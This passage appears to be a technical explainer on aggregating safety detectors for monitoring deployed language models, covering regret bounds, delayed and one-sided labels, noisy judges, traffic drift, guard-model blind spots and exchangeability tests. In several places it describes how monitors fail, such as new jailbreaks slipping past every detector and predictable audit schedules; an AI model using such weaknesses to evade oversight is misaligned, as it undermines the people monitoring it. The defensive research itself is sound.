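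Giving misses more weight doesn't tighten the bound, which stays at 2.4 times the silent detector's loss. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 100, the range of losses is 100 times as wide, so the full-record bound grows from 2,400 to 240,000, and the silent detector's loss grows from 1,000 to 100,000. If a miss instead has a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.01, the bound stays at 2,400 and the silent detector's loss at 1,000.

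Weighting misses and false alarms differently can change which detector is best, as in the six-round example. If 1,000 of about a million outputs are unsafe, a detector that catches 90% of them and raises false alarms on 1% of the safe ones makes 100 misses and about 10,000 false alarms. That is about ten times as many mistakes as never flagging anything. If a miss counts as 1 and a false alarm as 0.01, the detector's total loss is about 200, a fifth of the loss from never flagging.

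A bound that shrinks with the best detector's loss is much more useful here. The first bound for multiplicative weights, (1 + η)M + (ln n)/η, also holds for weighted losses between 0 and 1 if M is the best detector's total loss. With M = 200 and η = 0.24, the monitor's expected loss is at most about 296. The operator can choose η without knowing M precisely. If the operator sets η for M = 1,000, the loss from silence, and M is actually 200, the bound is about 329.

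The low-memory bounds that improve with M are useful only if some detector is almost perfect. However, a monitor can run multiplicative weights on a fixed random sample of 1,000 detectors. If the best detector in the sample has a total loss of 250, the monitor's total loss is at most about 333.

The operator can also control false alarms and missed unsafe outputs separately. Safe outputs are plentiful, so the operator can use earlier ones to find and remove detectors that raise false alarms too often, for example on more than 1% of safe outputs. The monitor then learns only from the 1,000 unsafe outputs, and multiplicative weights misses at most about 76 more of them than the best remaining detector. The 1% limit may not hold for the monitor itself, because a monitor that switches detectors could follow each one just when it raises many false alarms. If the safe outputs are independent draws,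 however, the monitor's expected false-alarm rate also stays within 1%.

Rare harm especially limits methods that test pools of detectors in turn. Estimating one detector's miss rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 unsafe outputs, and collecting that many requires monitoring 100,000 outputs. A million outputs allow ten such tests, so pools of 1,000 would cover at most a tenth of the detectors.

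### What the monitor keeps while it waits

If each label arrives 10,000 outputs late, the monitor still needs every detector's verdict on the output it describes. The table shows several ways to keep this information for the 10,000 pending outputs, assuming 4 kB of text per output.

| What the monitor keeps | Memory |
|---|---|
| One byte per verdict, all 100,000 detectors | 1 GB |
| One bit per verdict, all 100,000 detectors | 125 MB |
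| One byte per verdict, a pool of 1,000 | 10 MB |
| One byte per score, 2,000 probes | 20 MB |
| The text alone | 40 MB |
| Hidden states of one token, 40 layers | 6.4 GB |

The 1 GB in the first row is 2,500 times the size of the record, so late labels strengthen the case for a small pool. But the probe scores determine all 100,000 verdicts and take only 20 MB. Each score needs only one byte because 50 thresholds divide the scores into 51 ranges.

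Storing the text and running the detectors later works well if the detectors are language models. The monitor needs one detector's verdict immediately to act, but it can run the others once a label arrives. If reviewers label only 1% of outputs, this avoids about 99% of the other detectors' computation. Storing the text works less well for probes, because the deployed model would have to process the text again to recreate its hidden states. Storing the hidden states takes 6.4 GB even for a single token per output, so storing the probes' scores is better.

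A delay also slows the search for a good pool. In the earlier search through about 100 useless pools, each pool would last about 11,300 rounds instead of 1,300, so the search would take longer than the whole run. The monitor can avoid this by keeping some labeled outputs and testing each new pool on them before following it.

### How a delay affects regret

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that a delay can multiply regret in the worst case. This happens if the traffic changes just as labels for the old traffic come in. The monitor then has to choose for 10,000 outputs at a time, as if the run had 100 rounds with losses of up to 10,000 each. Multiplicative weights has a regret bound of about 24 for 100 rounds with losses of up to 1, so the bound becomes about 240,000, or 24% of the million outputs. If the outputs are drawn independently,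 the delay adds only about 10,000 mistakes.

Some general methods for handling delay use a lot of memory. *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (2019) describes BOLD, which runs independent copies of the learner on separate sets of rounds. A delay of 10,000 rounds would require about 10,000 copies, which would take 4 GB if each kept a full record. Updating a single record as labels arrive avoids the extra copies.

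The monitor may also be able to ignore most outputs whose labels are pending. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2025) studies a learner that can track only a limited number of rounds at once and loses the feedback from all others. With full feedback and a fixed delay, tracking a constant number of rounds gives the same order of regret as tracking all of them. If delays vary, a number proportional to log T is enough, and log T is about 14 here. This requires the learner either to know each delay in advance or to be able to stop tracking a round early. In the second case, it must also know the longest possible delay, and that delay adds to the regret.

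A monitor that learns from one random output in each block of 10,000 gets only 100 labels from a million outputs. By a rough calculation, the delay already reduces the worst case to about 100 effective rounds, so the other labels would not improve the bound much. They are still worth keeping because they help a lot on steadier traffic.

*Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) extends the approach to learners that choose from a continuous range, which could include the weights for combining probe scores. Several of its bounds depend on the largest number of rounds awaiting feedback at once instead of the longest delay, so a single review that takes a month would do little harm.

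### Auditing outputs at random

When reviewers can't label everything, the simplest unbiased approach is to choose outputs for review at random. Theorists call this label-efficient prediction, the subject of *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004). The method works like this:

1. The monitor follows a detector as usual.
2. With probability q, it sends the output to a reviewer.
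3. When a label arrives, it divides every detector's loss by q and updates the weights. If there is no label, the weights stay the same.

If an output has a q = 1% chance of review, the monitor counts a mistake found in it as 100 mistakes, which makes up on average for the 99 outputs it didn't check. When all outputs have the same chance of review, this weighting only changes the scale of the losses. It is essential when some outputs are more likely to be reviewed than others.

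For m expected audits in T rounds, the expected regret is at most

R ≤ T × √(ln n / (2m))

This follows from applying the usual bound to the audited rounds and scaling up. In the running example, a 1% audit gives 10,000 labels and a bound of 24,000 mistakes, ten times the bound when every round is labelled. No method can do much better in the worst case. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) cites a lower bound of order T√(ln n / m) from earlier work.

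Random audits also work with low-memory methods, which can count only the audited outputs as rounds. With 1,000 words of memory, the formula then gives an average regret of 10% instead of 1%.

If 1 output in 1,000 is unsafe, auditing 1% of outputs finds only about ten unsafe ones in the whole run. A detector that catches half of all unsafe outputs has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching all ten. If all 100,000 detectors were this poor and made independent errors, about 100 of them would appear to miss nothing.

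### Choosing which outputs to audit

Castro and colleagues save labels by auditing less often when the detectors agree. Let A be the share of the total weight on detectors that mark the output as unsafe. The monitor audits with probability 4A(1 − A) + η/3, capped at 1. In the running example, it always audits when the weight is evenly split, audits 36% of the time when A is 10%, and audits 0.3% of the time when the detectors all agree.

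This method uses fewer labels and keeps the full bound of 2,400 mistakes, though in the worst case it may still need a label for nearly every output. If one detector's expected loss is lower than every other's by at least Δ in each round, the method needs only about √T/Δ² labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. With those included, the guaranteed limit on labels is over a million for Δ = 0.1 in the running example, so no saving is guaranteed there.

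The method did much better in simulations. Castro and colleagues used 225 detectors, each applying a different threshold to the same number, much like thresholds on a probe score. Over 50,000 rounds, the monitor's regret was only slightly higher than with all the labels, although it used far fewer. But a new attack that gets past every detector causes no disagreement, so the monitor would audit only about 3 of 1,000 such outputs.

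Reviewers can also check outputs before the monitor releases them. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, a 2024 paper, lets a learner see the best action before it acts in k of the T rounds. If the learner gets feedback only in those rounds, its regret is of order T² ln n / k². Ignoring constants, 100,000 reviews then leave the monitor with about 1,150 more mistakes than the best detector, compared with 7,600 if reviewers check the same number of outputs afterwards. The difference is smaller because the monitor makes no mistakes on the outputs that reviewers check first, while the best detector still does. With 10,000 reviews, this bound is worse than the one for checking afterwards.

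An earlier method, *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2021), instead uses its label budget to estimate how accurate one deployed model currently is. It starts from a simple schedule that requests a batch of labels, waits, and repeats. It also learns how well changes in the inputs predict changes in accuracy. If this relationship is reliable and the inputs look stable, it waits longer before the next batch. It needs only constant memory.

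Ginart and colleagues prove that MLDemon is close to the best possible when the traffic changes gradually. If accuracy can change by at most 0.001 percentage points per output, drift alone could make an estimate wrong by 10 points after 10,000 outputs without labels. A jailbreak that spreads overnight could break the assumption of gradual change. Ginart and colleagues also show that requesting labels only when the inputs look unusual gives no useful worst-case guarantee, because accuracy can fall without any visible change in the inputs.

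The labels MLDemon uses could update the record of every detector in a pool, although MLDemon itself doesn't choose among detectors. A fixed audit schedule is riskier than random audits when users might work out the schedule. This also applies to one method in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026), which requests feedback on a language model after a set number of uses.

### When reviewers see only flagged outputs

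Many review systems send people only the outputs that the monitor flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe and the monitor follows detector P, which flags 50 of the unsafe outputs and no safe ones. Detector Q is better overall but looks worse on the reviewed outputs, because they include none of the unsafe outputs that P missed.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs caught, among the 50 that P flags | 50 | 40 |
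| Unsafe outputs caught, among the other 50 | 0 | 45 |
| False alarms | 0 | 5 |
| Mistakes on reviewed outputs | 0 | 10 |
| Mistakes on all outputs | 50 | 20 |

Detector P looks perfect because nobody checks the outputs it misses. More labels of the same kind would not correct this. If the monitor followed a detector that never flags anything, it would get no labels, and nobody would ever find the detector's misses. If the operator instead gets labels only for released outputs, nobody finds out which blocked outputs were harmless.

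Theorists call this the apple tasting problem, because the only way to find out whether an apple is rotten is to taste it. In monitoring, flagging an output corresponds to tasting an apple. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give a method that sometimes flags outputs at random:

1. The monitor computes A, the share of the weight on detectors that mark the output as unsafe.
2. It flags the output with probability (1 − η)A + η.
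3. If it flags the output, it gets the label and divides each detector's loss by the probability of flagging.
4. It lowers the weights as in Hedge. If it doesn't flag the output, the weights stay the same.

The regret is at most 3√(T ln n), or about 10,200 in the running example, roughly four times the bound when all labels are available. The best η is about 0.0024, so the random flags add at most about 2,400 reviews on average. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) classes this as an "easy" partial-feedback problem, where regret grows as √T. In harder problems, regret grows as T^(2/3) or T.

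If one detector is perfect, the monitor doesn't need random flags. It can flag an output whenever any remaining detector does, and delete every detector that raises a false alarm. The monitor never misses an unsafe output, because the perfect detector always remains. With 2,000 detectors for one category of harm, it raises at most 1,999 false alarms, however long it runs.

Raman and colleagues also describe an older conversion for the same situation. It takes a method that makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses with all labels, and turns it into one that makes at most M₊ + 2√(TM₋) mistakes on average over T outputs with one-sided labels. Majority elimination on 2,000 detectors could make up to 10 misses, which gives a bound of about 6,300 mistakes over a million outputs. Flagging an output whenever any detector flags it is better in this case.

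These methods store something for every detector. An operator with a small pool can instead audit some unflagged outputs at random. Suppose the monitor flags 10,000 of the million outputs, including 900 of the 1,000 unsafe ones. Reviewing half the flagged outputs and 0.5% of the rest takes about 9,950 reviews and finds about 450 unsafe outputs, while a uniform 1% audit would find about ten. The monitor counts each mistake on a flagged output as 2 and each mistake on an unflagged output as 200, so the totals are right on average. They are still noisy for the 100 unsafe outputs the monitor missed, because reviewers have only a 39% chance of seeing any of them.

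### When labels are wrong

Random errors in labels do limited damage if all mistakes count equally. Suppose each label is wrong with probability 20%, regardless of the output and the detectors. A detector's expected measured error rate is then 20% plus 0.6 times its true rate. Detectors keep the same ranking by expected error rate, but the differences between them shrink. The full-record regret bound rises from 2,400 to 4,000.

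The same kind of error can reverse the ranking when harm is rare and misses count more than false alarms. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is unsafe and 1% of labels are wrong, a million outputs will include about 10,000 safe ones labeled "unsafe" and only 990 unsafe ones labeled correctly. The table uses a loss of 1 for a miss and 0.01 for a false alarm.

| Detector | True loss | Loss with 1% wrong labels |
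|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 1,000 | 10,980 |
| Catches 90%, false alarms on 1% of safe outputs | 200 | 10,088 |
| Flags everything | 9,990 | 9,890 |

With these labels, the monitor would learn to flag everything. A second review of only the outputs labelled "unsafe", about 11,000 of them, would fix most of the labelling errors. If this review also had a 1% error rate, and its errors were independent of the first review's, only about 100 safe outputs would still have the wrong label.

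A second review doesn't help if both reviewers make the same mistakes. An operator might use a language model as an automated judge, and some detectors might miss the same unsafe outputs as the judge, perhaps because they were trained on its labels. Suppose 100 outputs are unsafe and the judge labels 30 of them "safe". Detector J misses the same 30 and makes no other mistakes. Detector K catches those 30 but misses 5 others.

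| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| True mistakes | 30 | 5 |
| Mistakes according to the judge | 0 | 35 |

J looks perfect, while K is penalized on the 30 outputs where it is right and the judge is wrong. The monitor learns to follow J, and its regret bound still holds, but only for losses as the judge measures them. More labels from the same judge would push it further toward J. The operator needs some labels from a source with different weaknesses, such as people who review a random sample of the outputs that the judge considers safe.

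### Learning from user reports

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a guardrail can learn from occasional reports of its mistakes. LiSA keeps one language model as the guardrail instead of choosing among detectors. It turns the reports into written rules and adds them to the model's prompt when they seem relevant. Some rules are broad, while others cover narrow situations where similar cases have different labels.

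LiSA uses a broad rule only after enough evidence supports it. It counts how often the rule agreed and disagreed with reported labels, then cautiously estimates the rule's accuracy from those counts. A rule with no contradictions needs about five supporting cases before LiSA uses it. This prevents a rule that was right once from counting as much as one that was right many times. A monitor could make the same mistake by trusting a new detector with one correct result as much as a detector with many.

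The experiments simulated five to ten days of use, with 50 or 60 cases a day, on two privacy benchmarks and one on harmful behaviour by AI agents. At the end of each day, the system received the cases it had got wrong, with their labels. The table gives the average final F1 score, which falls with both missed harm and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect guardrail. For two of the columns, Kim and colleagues flipped some of the reported labels at random.

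| Method | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Retrieves similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Uses broad rules only | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad rules alone work well with correct labels but lose most of their advantage when 20% of labels are wrong, because one bad report can affect many later decisions. Much of LiSA's robustness comes from the evidence requirement, without which its score with 20% wrong labels falls to 0.854.

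The simulated reports were more informative than real ones would be. Kim and colleagues flipped labels independently, so the results don't show what happens when reports share a detector's errors. The system also received a report of every mistake it made, so no report meant the decision was right. In a live service, the operator learns only of mistakes that somebody reports, and a user who asked for harmful help has no reason to report getting it.

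## Whether deployment traffic fits the assumptions

The pool algorithm for random order works if the best detector makes mistakes at a fairly steady rate. That rate can drift somewhat because the allowance for dropping a pool includes a wide margin. With the original margin and a million rounds, a newly drawn detector can be wrong 10 percentage points more often than its average for about 22,000 rounds before it exceeds the allowance.

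A sudden attack is more dangerous. Suppose the best detector is normally wrong 5% of the time, and the monitor draws it just before a run of outputs that all fool it. The detector exceeds the allowance after about 250 of these outputs. If the attack came after 100,000 ordinary rounds, the detector would exceed the allowance only after about 5,000 of them.

An operator therefore needs to know how much the detectors' error rates change over time. Most of the public evidence is about how users' requests change, which affects error rates only if detectors are more accurate on some kinds of request than others. For example, if a detector is wrong on 20% of roleplay and 1% of everything else, its overall error rate rises from 1.6% to 2.7% when roleplay grows from 3% to 9% of traffic.

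### Changes over months

Much of the evidence comes from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access in return for agreeing to have their conversations recorded.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, sorted the English prompts by time and split them into 12 periods. They compared each period's prompts with earlier ones using MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are, with scores near 1 meaning almost no difference. The average score was 0.54, compared with 0.96 between random samples from the whole collection. The two scores would have been about the same if the prompts had arrived in random order. Similarity also fell as the gap in time grew. These results are strong evidence that the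 order was not random, but they don't show whether any detector's error rate changed.

New users seem to cause much of this kind of change. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of tasks, and text generation rose from 6% to 12%. But the approximately 12,000 users they followed individually changed their habits very little. On the measures they compared, the population changed about three times as much as individuals did.

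If people's habits are stable, an operator who keeps one record per customer may find that each customer's traffic is closer to random order than the traffic of the whole service. However, Hicke and Tomlinson measured broad features such as the type of task, and a customer that is a company can gain new users.

WildChat is an unusual sample. Hicke and Tomlinson found that it contains too many experienced users and, in its later months, large spikes of prompts built from identical templates, so they excluded everything from September 2024 onwards. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that one category of topics grew from 34% of WildChat conversations in January 2025 to 60% in June, and automated prompts may account for part of that growth.

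### Model and policy updates

An update to the deployed model can abruptly change its outputs, even if users send the same requests. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic toxicity classifiers on WildChat. In April and May 2023, the chatbot's turns were toxic more often than the users' turns. The chatbot's rate dropped sharply after June, which they attribute mainly to a model update that OpenAI released on 27 June. The timing fits this explanation, but they had no comparison group that kept the old model.

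Operators also change which models people can use. Zhao and colleagues suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 to save money, so all of WildChat's outputs in those months came from GPT-3.5.

Requests can also differ between models. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) finds that roleplay was 186% more common in conversations with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, while programming was 52% less common. People used the two models at different times, so the change of model may not have caused these differences.

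A policy change directly affects the labels. If an operator decides that detailed medical advice is unsafe, a detector that still allows it starts making mistakes as soon as the policy changes. No dataset here measures this effect, but it follows from how the monitor computes losses. The operator knows when the policy changes and can restart the monitor's records then.

### Conversations, cycles and bursts

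About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn, and the average is 2.5 turns. Only 3.7% have more than ten turns, but these contain at least 16% of all turns. Turns in the same conversation often concern the same subject, so a detector that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the next. A busy service mixes turns from many conversations, so these mistakes rarely form a long consecutive run, but the correlation still reduces the independent evidence. If all turns in a conversation had the same result, a million outputs would amount to only about 400,000 independent tests.

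Traffic volume follows clear daily and weekly cycles. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to one platform over a year and found that traffic was heaviest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC). *ServeGen* (2025) reports similar daily peaks, along with bursts of requests.

A change in volume alone doesn't violate the random-order assumption, because the theory is stated in terms of outputs, not hours. If traffic doubles every afternoon but the mix of outputs stays the same, the order can still be random. The mix probably does change during the day, since people in different regions are awake at different times. Seegmiller and Preum found an average MAUVE score of only 0.05 between prompts from different places, which indicates a much bigger difference than between time periods. *Curious Rhythms* (2023) finds that Wikipedia readers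 choose different topics at different hours. Neither study measures how the share of harmful outputs changes during the day.

Bursts of similar attacks are also plausible. Zhao and colleagues found seven jailbreak prompts that users had copied from the internet and sent a total of 9,845 times. One prompt accounted for 3,903 of these messages, which came from only 211 users, an average of about 18 each. These totals cover the whole period, so they don't show whether the copies arrived together.

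WildChat contains measured bursts of templated prompts, mostly for harmless tasks such as translation. These bursts could still affect a monitor, because a detector that raises a false alarm on one template may repeat the mistake thousands of times in a few days.

### What users do after a block

A monitor's blocks can change what users send next, and when they do, the traffic is in neither random order nor arbitrary order. Harmless users can react to blocks this way, as can attackers. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had used chatbots for mental health support described refusals that misread their intentions, and some wanted a chance to explain themselves. No published study of conversation logs seems to measure how blocks change the next request, so the size of this effect is unknown.

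### Guard models on unfamiliar failures

Studies of detectors give more direct evidence that error rates can change. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD, a benchmark that tests how well monitors recognize kinds of failure that were absent from their training data. Existing guard models (language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe) have seen so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find a new one, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded certain failures.

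The guard models were then tested on seven of the missing failures, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, insecure code, and false claims about using software tools. Each threshold was set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

Feng and colleagues' main guard model caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations. On unfamiliar failures, its catch rate ranged from 82.7% for responses that try to control the user to 0% for insecure code. They report an average of 38.8%, which includes the familiar set. The average over the seven unfamiliar sets is 31.3%. The averages in the table also exclude the familiar set.

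| Monitor | Familiar failures caught | Unfamiliar failures caught | False alarms on Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard model | 90.8% | 31.3% | 0% |
| Five guard models, highest score | 90.3% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 91.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard model and both | 91.1% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a conversation's hidden states are from those of the training conversations. Both identify unusual conversations, whether or not they are harmful.

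Five guard models did slightly worse than one because their scores were highly correlated. The two measures of unusualness helped more because they respond to different things. This suggests that the number of detectors matters less than how different they are. Even 100,000 detectors could miss a new failure if they were all trained on the same examples.

The last column shows the false alarms that result from treating unusual conversations as unsafe. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, and the monitor with Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all of them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data for that measure reduced the false alarm rate to 7.6%.

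MOOD has no timestamps, so it can't show how often unfamiliar failures arrive in practice, but it does show how much a detector's accuracy can fall when they do. A guard model that misses 9% of familiar unsafe conversations would miss all the insecure code in MOOD. If such outputs became common halfway through a run, the guard model's mistakes would not be in random order.

### A guardrail that learns new jailbreaks

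Another response to new attacks is to update the detector. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) began by testing LlamaGuard, a widely used guard model. It caught 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts. When they disguised the same prompts with three jailbreak methods, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%.

Their own guardrail, AdaptiveGuard, is a much smaller model that also uses Mahalanobis distance to recognize unusual prompts. When it finds one, it updates a small part of its parameters. They tested it on ten jailbreak methods:

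1. They applied each method to 105 unsafe prompts. AdaptiveGuard had to recognize the results as unusual without flagging ordinary prompts. It achieved an F1 score of 96.1%.
2. They arranged the recognized attacks into ten waves, one for each method, and kept 50 prompts from each wave for testing.
3. They showed AdaptiveGuard the remaining prompts in each wave one at a time and updated it after each prompt.

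AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38), while LlamaGuard, updated the same way, needed a median of four. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard's median F1 score on ordinary prompts was 85%, compared with 80% for the best version of LlamaGuard.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than live traffic. Yang and colleagues chose the order of the attacks, and each wave contained only one method. Every prompt used for an update was a real attack, so the test doesn't show what happens when harmless but unusual prompts trigger updates. AdaptiveGuard had also learned to recognize unusual prompts from about 17,000 other jailbreak prompts, which may have made the test attacks more familiar.

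In the main test, the model was reset before each wave. In another test, it went through all ten waves in sequence without a reset and caught every test prompt from each attack. But its detection of each attack was measured just after it had learned that attack, so the result doesn't show how well it still detected earlier ones.

A monitor can include a detector that learns among its candidates, since the theorems for arbitrary order don't require a detector to behave consistently. Such a detector doesn't suit the random-order algorithm, because its mistakes come mainly at the start of each new attack.

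### One calibrated threshold

A simpler approach is to choose one good detector and set its threshold carefully. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that checks an output while the model is still producing it and raises an alarm as soon as a safety score falls below a fixed threshold.

To set the threshold, the operator needs labelled examples and a limit on the false-alarm rate. The method picks the highest threshold that keeps false alarms on those examples within the limit, after a small correction for the number of examples. With 999 safe examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most 49 of them. The expected false-alarm rate on future safe outputs is then at most 5%. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit with high probability instead of on average. The same approach can limit misses, but this causes more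 false alarms.

Schirmer and colleagues compared this monitor with e-valuator, a more complicated method that trains a separate model for each step of the output. They used three datasets:

- **Mathematics problems**, with step-by-step solutions by two language models. A separate model scored each step.
- **Red-teaming conversations**, in which people tried to get harmful responses from a language model. LlamaGuard scored each turn.
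- **FineHarm**, a set of safe and harmful responses. A model trained on similar data scored each token.

The simple threshold kept false alarms under control on all three datasets. It caught nearly all the harmful responses in FineHarm but less than 80% in the red-teaming conversations, where one version of e-valuator did better. It usually raised its alarms earlier. On the mathematics problems, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through.

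With one calibrated threshold per probe, the running example has only 2,000 detectors, few enough for a full record. This weakens the case for many detectors in one respect.

Setting a threshold doesn't remove the need to choose among probes, because a threshold can't improve a poor score. In one test on the mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate model's scores with the language model's own confidence in its words. With the false-alarm limit at 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%. Schirmer and colleagues compared ways of using one score. They didn't test whether combining several would work better, but they suggest it as future work.

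The calibrated threshold also relies on the labelled examples and the deployment data being exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This applies to whole conversations or responses, so the turns within a conversation can depend on one another in any way. If traffic changes after calibration, the limit on false alarms may no longer hold. In an extreme example, the Swahili test in MOOD, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 98.4%.

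### Replaying a log in different orders

No published trial appears to have run the low-memory algorithms on real safety detectors. In the closest work, Ghosh and colleagues used only three detectors and a full record, and Woodruff and colleagues simulated the detectors. So there is no direct evidence that these algorithms improve monitoring, or that the order of real traffic makes them perform worse.

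An operator can test the effect of order on past data:

1. Take a log of labelled outputs with timestamps and every detector's score. The labels should come from random audits, not only from flagged outputs.
2. Sort the conversations by starting time, keep the turns of each one together, and run the aggregator (the algorithm that chooses among the detectors). Record its total loss.
3. Shuffle the conversations and run the aggregator again with the same settings. Do this for 200 shuffles.
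4. Rank the 201 total losses from lowest to highest.

The operator should average several runs for each ordering, because the pools are random and a lucky draw could hide the effect of order. The operator should also choose the settings on different data, since settings tuned to the real order would make results on that order look better than results on the shuffles.

If the conversations arrived in random order, the real order is another shuffle and is equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks. The chance that it has the highest loss is 1 in 201, or about 0.5%, and the chance that it is among the five highest or the five lowest is about 5%. The best single detector has the same total loss in every ordering, so any difference in the aggregator's loss between orderings is an equal difference in regret.

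A very low rank is also evidence against random order. In the earlier example where detector H overtakes detector G late in the run, weight sharing makes at most about 16,100 mistakes in the real order. After a shuffle, G is wrong 3.9% of the time throughout and H 9.2%, so a monitor can't expect to do much better than G's 39,000 mistakes. The real order would therefore have the lowest loss by a wide margin. Ordinary multiplicative weights would make about 39,000 mistakes in either order.

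The result therefore depends on the aggregator as well as the traffic. A middling rank means only that order made no clear difference to this aggregator on this log. An extreme rank can come from a difference too small to matter, especially in a large log, so the operator should check the size of the difference as well as the rank.

Shuffling whole conversations keeps the turns within each one together and in order in every run. If individual turns were shuffled instead, the real order could stand out only because neighbouring turns are related, even if the conversations arrived in random order. The time-ordered run must group turns in the same way, or the comparison would also measure the effect of mixing conversations together.

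Other shuffles can help to find the cause. If the operator shuffles conversations only within each day, any remaining difference comes from daily cycles or short bursts. Shuffling the order of the days, but not the conversations within them, shows the effect of slower changes. The operator should either freeze any detector that learns or retrain it from the start in each run, because a detector trained on the full log has already seen the later attacks.

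Replaying logged traffic can't show how users would respond to a different monitor, because the log contains only the requests they sent after the old monitor's decisions. If the new monitor had blocked an output that the old one released, the user might have reworded the request, but the log shows only what they wrote after getting the answer. An aggregator that does well in a replay could therefore still fail against people who adapt.

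To measure users' reactions, an operator would need a live experiment that randomly assigns each user to one of two acceptable monitors, or one of two refusal messages, and compares what the two groups send next.

Public data can support only a limited version of the replay. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes the largest public release of WildChat, which covers April 2023 to July 2025 with timestamps accurate to the second. But the release leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, the ones a monitor most needs to recognize. The platform data from Nixon and colleagues record the time and length of each request but not its text.

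Automatic labels are also unreliable. At least one of Zhao and colleagues' two classifiers flagged 6.6% of the chatbot's turns, but only 2.5% were flagged by both. In a manual check of user turns that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic. An operator who used either classifier for labels would therefore count many correct flags as false alarms.

### Testing the order of live traffic

A replay tests the order after the fact. An operator can also test live traffic with a conformal test martingale, which works like a series of bets against exchangeability:

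1. Give each labelled conversation a score, such as 1 if a chosen detector got it wrong and 0 if it got it right.
2. Compare the score with those of earlier conversations to get a p-value, which is roughly the share of scores so far that are at least as high. Break ties at random.
3. Start with a wealth of 1 and bet on each new p-value, at odds that would be fair if all values between 0 and 1 were equally likely.
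4. Raise an alarm if the wealth passes a chosen limit, such as 100.

If the conversations are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then caps the chance of ever reaching 100 at 1%, however long the test runs. *WATCH* (2025) describes this alarm rule for AI systems in use, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) provides software for it.

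For example, suppose a detector has been wrong in 5% of conversations, so a mistake gives a p-value below about 0.05. Someone who suspects the error rate will rise to 15% could triple the wealth after each such p-value and reduce it by 10.5% after any other. These odds are fair as long as the error rate stays at 5%. If it rises to 15%, the wealth typically grows from 1 to 100 within about 65 labelled conversations.

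The same strategy typically loses about 5% of its wealth per conversation while nothing changes, so after a long quiet period it would have too little left to raise an alarm. One solution is to start a new bet each week, with a false-alarm chance of at most 1% per week.

This test needs very little memory. When the scores are only 0 or 1, the monitor stores the number of conversations, the number of mistakes and the current wealth. *Betting on Moments* (2026, code public) explains that the betting strategy must use only the p-values. A strategy based on the full data could never gain wealth under exchangeability, so it could never gather evidence against exchangeability.

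The test should use one score per conversation, because related turns within a conversation could trigger an alarm even if the conversations arrive in random order. The detector that produces the scores should also stay fixed, since any learning it does could look like a change in the traffic. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines this problem for models that adapt while in use.

The test cannot detect some changes. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that exchangeability can fail while the p-values remain evenly spread, even when the scoring rule makes the best possible use of information about traffic before the change. For example, a detector may start to miss one kind of attack while improving equally on another. Its error rate stays the same, although a different detector may now be the best. Testing several detectors separately makes it more likely that at least one test will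 detect the change. With ten detectors, raising the limit for each from 100 to 1,000 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 1% or less.
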